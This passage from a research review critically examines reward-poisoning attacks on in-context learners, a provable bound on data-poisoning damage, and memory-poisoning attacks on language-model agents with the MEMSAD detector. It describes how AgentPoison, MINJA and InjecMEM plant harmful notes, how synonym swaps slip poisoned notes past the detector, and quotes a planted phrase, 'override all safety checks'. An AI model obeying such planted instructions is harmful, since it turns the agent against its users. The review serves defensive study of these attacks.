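| UCB | 16.0 | 17.6 | 88.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 17.9 | 82.5 |

Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm, picks each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. The robust versions allow for corrupted rewards, and Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned them to perform better than with their original settings.

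The adversarially trained model did far better than the others against trained attackers. But those attackers came from other training runs of the same method, so they had learned to beat similar models rather than this one. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not freeze the finished model and train a new attacker against it. The standard algorithms faced a harder test in this respect, because they stayed fixed while attackers trained against them.

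The random attack stayed within the same budget and did nearly twice as much damage to the adversarially trained model as the trained attackers did, so a new attacker might outdo them too. At an equilibrium, no random attack could do more damage than the attacker's own strategy. The trained attackers were therefore far from the model's worst case.

One possible explanation is that the model learns to treat suspiciously low rewards as a sign of a good action, because a trained attacker knows which action is best and concentrates on making it look bad. Results from a second set of tasks, in which ten actions shared a common structure, fit this explanation. With 20% of rewards open to attack, the model's regret was 1.4 under attack and 3.9 without an attack. If the model relies on this pattern, an attacker could mislead it by making the rewards for a worse action suspiciously low.

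Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained attackers that choose each false reward after seeing everything the learner has done so far in the episode. They call these attackers adaptive, but the attackers adapt to the learner's recent behaviour, not to the finished defence. The simpler attackers shift each action's reward by a fixed amount.

| Model's training | Attackers that use the history | Attackers with fixed shifts | No attack |
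|---|---|---|---|
| Against attackers that use the history | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| Against attackers with fixed shifts | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| No adversarial training | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |

Training against fixed shifts gave little or no protection against the more flexible attackers, since the difference between 88.1 and 97.9 is well within the margin of error. The Go programs were likewise unprepared for a new kind of attacker after training against known ones. The model trained against the flexible attackers also coped with fixed shifts, but had higher regret when nobody attacked.

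The advantage over standard methods was smaller in a task with many states. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2, and the attacker could change a reward by at most 1. During training, one attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3. The agent had never received a reward of 3, and it moved somewhere worse and stayed there. After another round of training, this change no longer misled it.

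Under attack, the finished model earned a reward of 241 per episode, about the same as a standard policy-gradient method (237), which improves its policy in small steps. However, the policy-gradient method needed 100 practice episodes in each new grid, while the model adapted within a single episode. Without an attack, adversarial training lowered the model's reward from 302 to 266. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, a later version of the paper, adds tests in Miniworld, a more complex environment.

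### A bound on long-run damage

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the damage that any attacker in its threat model can do, including attackers that haven't been tested. The learner updates its parameters after every data point, and the attacker supplies each point with a fixed probability. The attacker can first see the parameters and the learner's whole history, but must choose from a known set of permitted points.

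The attacker faces a Markov decision process, as in the framework of McMahan and colleagues, but this one doesn't grow with the length of training. Its state is just θ, which contains everything about the past that affects later learning.

Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. Bose and colleagues prove that for any function λ, the attacker's long-run average damage is at most

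c = the maximum over θ and the attacker's point of [ ℓ(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ].

To see why, we can rearrange this to get ℓ(θ) ≤ c + λ(θ) − expected λ(θ′) at every step. When we add up these inequalities over many steps, each λ(θ′) cancels with the λ(θ) of the next step, leaving only the first and last λ terms. Their effect on the average shrinks to zero as long as λ stays bounded. The calculation doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy, so the bound also covers attacks nobody has thought of.

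Suppose a learner estimates a quantity whose true value is 0 by moving its estimate halfway towards each new data point. Honest points are always 0, but the attacker supplies 10% of the points and can choose anything between −1 and 1. The damage is the squared error. With λ(θ) = 1.6θ² and an attacker that sends 1, the expression in brackets is

0.04 + 0.08θ − 0.2θ².

This is highest at θ = 0.2, where it equals 0.048, and negative estimates give the same maximum. No attack can therefore push the average squared error above 0.048. The strongest attack always sends 1 and causes an average squared error of 0.04, so the bound is 20% too high. Adding a suitable multiple of |θ| to λ would lower the bound to exactly 0.04. Bose and colleagues use only quadratic functions because these make the best bound easy to compute, and no quadratic gives a bound noticeably better than 0.048 here.

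A bound like this can also guide the choice of learning rate. If the learner moves only a tenth of the way towards each point, the strongest attack causes an average squared error of about 0.015. Even an extremely slow learner can't get the error below 0.01, because the attacker shifts the average data point from 0 to 0.1. Unlike in the games that Yao and colleagues studied, slower learning can't completely undo the attack here, because the attacker's share of the data never shrinks.

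### Where the bound applies

The theorem covers any update rule of this form, but a useful bound requires a maximum that the designer can compute. Bose and colleagues show how to compute it for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which sort items into two classes using a weighted sum of their features. They argue that the classifier method extends to more than two classes, and they leave deep networks to future work.

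For estimating an average, the proposed defence adds random noise to each update. In simulations with 20-dimensional data, Bose and colleagues report much lower error with this defence than without it. But the noise can't help against the strongest attacker, which can ignore it and do the same damage as before, and the noise adds error of its own. Their bound also rises with the amount of noise, so the improvement in the simulations must have some other cause, such as a weaker attack.

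The defence for classifiers is more plausible. It chooses the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero and so limits how large an attacker can make them. The designer picks the settings that minimise

loss without an attack + κ × bound on the loss under attack,

where κ sets how much weight to give the bound. Choosing the settings this way resembles a Stackelberg commitment.

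Bose and colleagues tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes from three standard datasets, with the attacker supplying 1% to 5% of the training data. For example, they chose settings using other pairs of handwritten digits, then trained a classifier to tell 1 from 7. Two of their three attacks used the classifier's current weights to find a damaging data point, and the third gave a genuine image the wrong label. The loss under attack was always below the bound. It was also below the bound when the classifier learned to predict how people had rated a language model's answers for helpfulness and correctness. In that test, badly chosen settings gave a higher bound and greater losses under attack.

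The strongest possible attack must lie between the best attack found and the bound. The paper plots both but doesn't quantify the gap. A large gap could mean that the bound is loose, and it probably is somewhat loose because the classifier version relies on several further approximations. It could also mean that the attacks were weak, since none of the three planned several steps ahead.

The classifiers' loss is at least 1 for every misclassified item, so a bound of 0.2 would guarantee an average error rate of at most 20%. A classifier with all its weights at zero has a loss of exactly 1, so a bound above 1 allows a higher loss than a classifier that has learned nothing would have.

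The threat model also assumes that the attacker can't choose when it supplies a point, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker that uses its whole 5% in a single burst. Because the bound depends on the honest data, a learner that starts a new task with settings from similar tasks has no guarantee until it knows what honest data for the new task look like.

### Poisoned memories

Many language-model agents save notes from one session to use in later ones. To find relevant notes, the agent converts each note and each new query into a list of numbers called an embedding, then retrieves the notes whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. An attacker who gets a harmful instruction into these saved notes may influence every later session in which the agent retrieves it.

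Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, proposes a detector that checks notes before the agent saves them. A poisoned note has to resemble the queries it targets, or the agent won't retrieve it. MEMSAD therefore compares each new note with recent queries and averages its highest similarity and its mean similarity to get a score. It rejects the note if this score exceeds

average score of genuine notes + κ × standard deviation of those scores,

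where κ was 2 in the main tests.

Gowda proves that if the score uses only the highest similarity, any small continuous change to a note's embedding that lowers the score also makes the note less similar to the query. But this may not hurt an attacker much, because the agent retrieves the closest notes, however low their similarity.

Suppose the agent retrieves five notes, the fifth-best genuine match has a similarity of 0.38, and the detector rejects anything above 0.44. A poisoned note with a similarity of 0.40 passes the detector, and the agent retrieves it. If the detector never rejects genuine notes, nearly every query it has on record will have a gap like this, because the best genuine match is at or below the threshold and the fifth-best is nearly always lower. The attacker still has to find wording that fits the gap and carries the harmful instruction. Gowda's guarantee of certain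 detection doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the poisoned note is closer to the query than the best genuine match by a set margin.

### What the equilibrium proof establishes

Gowda describes the contest as a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to a detector and the attacker responds with poisoned notes. The defender wants to minimise

share of targeted queries that retrieve a poisoned note + λ × share of genuine notes rejected,

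where λ is the weight on false alarms. Gowda's proof that an equilibrium exists considers only detectors that reject scores above a threshold, with κ in a fixed range.

The proof also ignores false alarms, which makes its result trivial. Lowering the threshold can never help the attacker, so the strictest threshold allowed is always the best. In one of Gowda's tests, a κ of 1 rejected 10% of genuine notes.

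An equilibrium may not exist when the game includes false alarms. Suppose the attacker's only useful note scores exactly 0.40, so every threshold below 0.40 stops it. If false alarms keep falling as the threshold rises, the defender wants the highest threshold below 0.40, but there is no such number. This matters little in practice, because a threshold of 0.399 would do nearly as well.

A more serious limitation is that proving an equilibrium exists doesn't show how much damage the attacker does in it. If every permitted threshold let every poisoned note through, the game would still have an equilibrium, with an attack success rate of 100%. Bose and colleagues bound the worst case, and Sasnauskas and colleagues measure the effects of particular attacks. Gowda's proof does neither, so any claim about the damage has to rest on the experiments.

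### Zero success for three attacks

Gowda tested three published attacks on a memory of 1,000 notes. AgentPoison writes notes directly into the memory and relies on a trigger phrase in the victim's query. Without a defence, the agent retrieved a poisoned note for 100% of the queries AgentPoison targeted. The rate was 14% for MINJA, which plants notes through ordinary queries, and 7% for InjecMEM, which needs only one interaction.

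The reported success rate of zero is for three checks used together, with a note rejected if any of them flags it. The checks are MEMSAD, a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that the defender puts into the wording of genuine notes) and a comparison with 16 sample queries. The table shows the share of poisoned notes each check caught.

| Check | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
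| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sample queries | 100% | 7% | 60% |
| MEMSAD | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Combination | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MEMSAD caught all the AgentPoison notes when its recent queries included the trigger phrase, but a defender may not have seen the trigger before the attack. Gowda attributes the perfect result against MINJA to MEMSAD, because MINJA can bypass the watermark by getting the agent itself to save the notes. But without the watermark, the other two checks could have caught at most 47% of MINJA's notes. The reported false-alarm rate of zero is also inconsistent with the sample-query check alone rejecting 1% of genuine notes.

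Gowda calls the combination's result the defender's "ideal equilibrium", in which the attacker's best response achieves nothing. That claim is true only if every set of notes the attacker could write fails, but the tests cover only three attacks, none designed to beat this combination. The existence proof doesn't support the claim either, because it covers a single threshold detector, not a combination of checks.

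The poisoned notes were also easy to recognise by their wording. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made no mistakes when Gowda asked it to sort notes into genuine and poisoned. The poisoned ones contained phrases such as "override all safety checks", which an attacker who expected a filter could have avoided.

### Swapping words to avoid detection

Gowda did test one attack designed against MEMSAD alone. The attacker knows the detector's settings. It replaces words with synonyms to lower a note's score while keeping the note among those the agent retrieves. With about four or five replacements per note, 80% to 100% of the notes escaped detection, and the agent retrieved them as often as before.

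MEMSAD might have missed many of these notes even without the synonyms. The next table compares the share it missed with and without synonyms, in the main tests and in a separate appendix test. The main figures come from two different experiments, so their conditions may not match exactly.

| Attack | Main tests: original | Main tests: synonyms | Appendix: original | Appendix: synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
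| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MINJA | 60% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| InjecMEM | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

On these figures, synonyms raised the share of missed notes by no more than 20 percentage points. Gowda says the attack works because synonyms barely change a note's embedding, so the agent still retrieves the note. But the detector's score depends on the same embedding, and Gowda estimates that the replacements change the score by at most 0.02. They can therefore get a note past the detector only if its score was already close to the threshold.

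The original detector caught none of the InjecMEM notes with synonyms, while an extended version that also looks for unusual combinations of letters caught 40%. Gowda did not test the synonym attack against the combination of three checks, so the reported success rate of zero was not measured against an attacker that adapts.

A defence that catches only some poisoned notes may do little to protect the agent. If each query has a 14% chance of retrieving a poisoned note, as with MINJA, an agent that handles five queries per session has a 95% chance of retrieving at least one within four sessions. Gowda also simulated 20 agents that shared a memory and sometimes saved copies of what they retrieved. With MEMSAD at its usual threshold, the poison reached 90% of the agents in 14 steps and eventually all 20, just as it did with no defence. A stricter threshold (κ = 1) stopped the spread.
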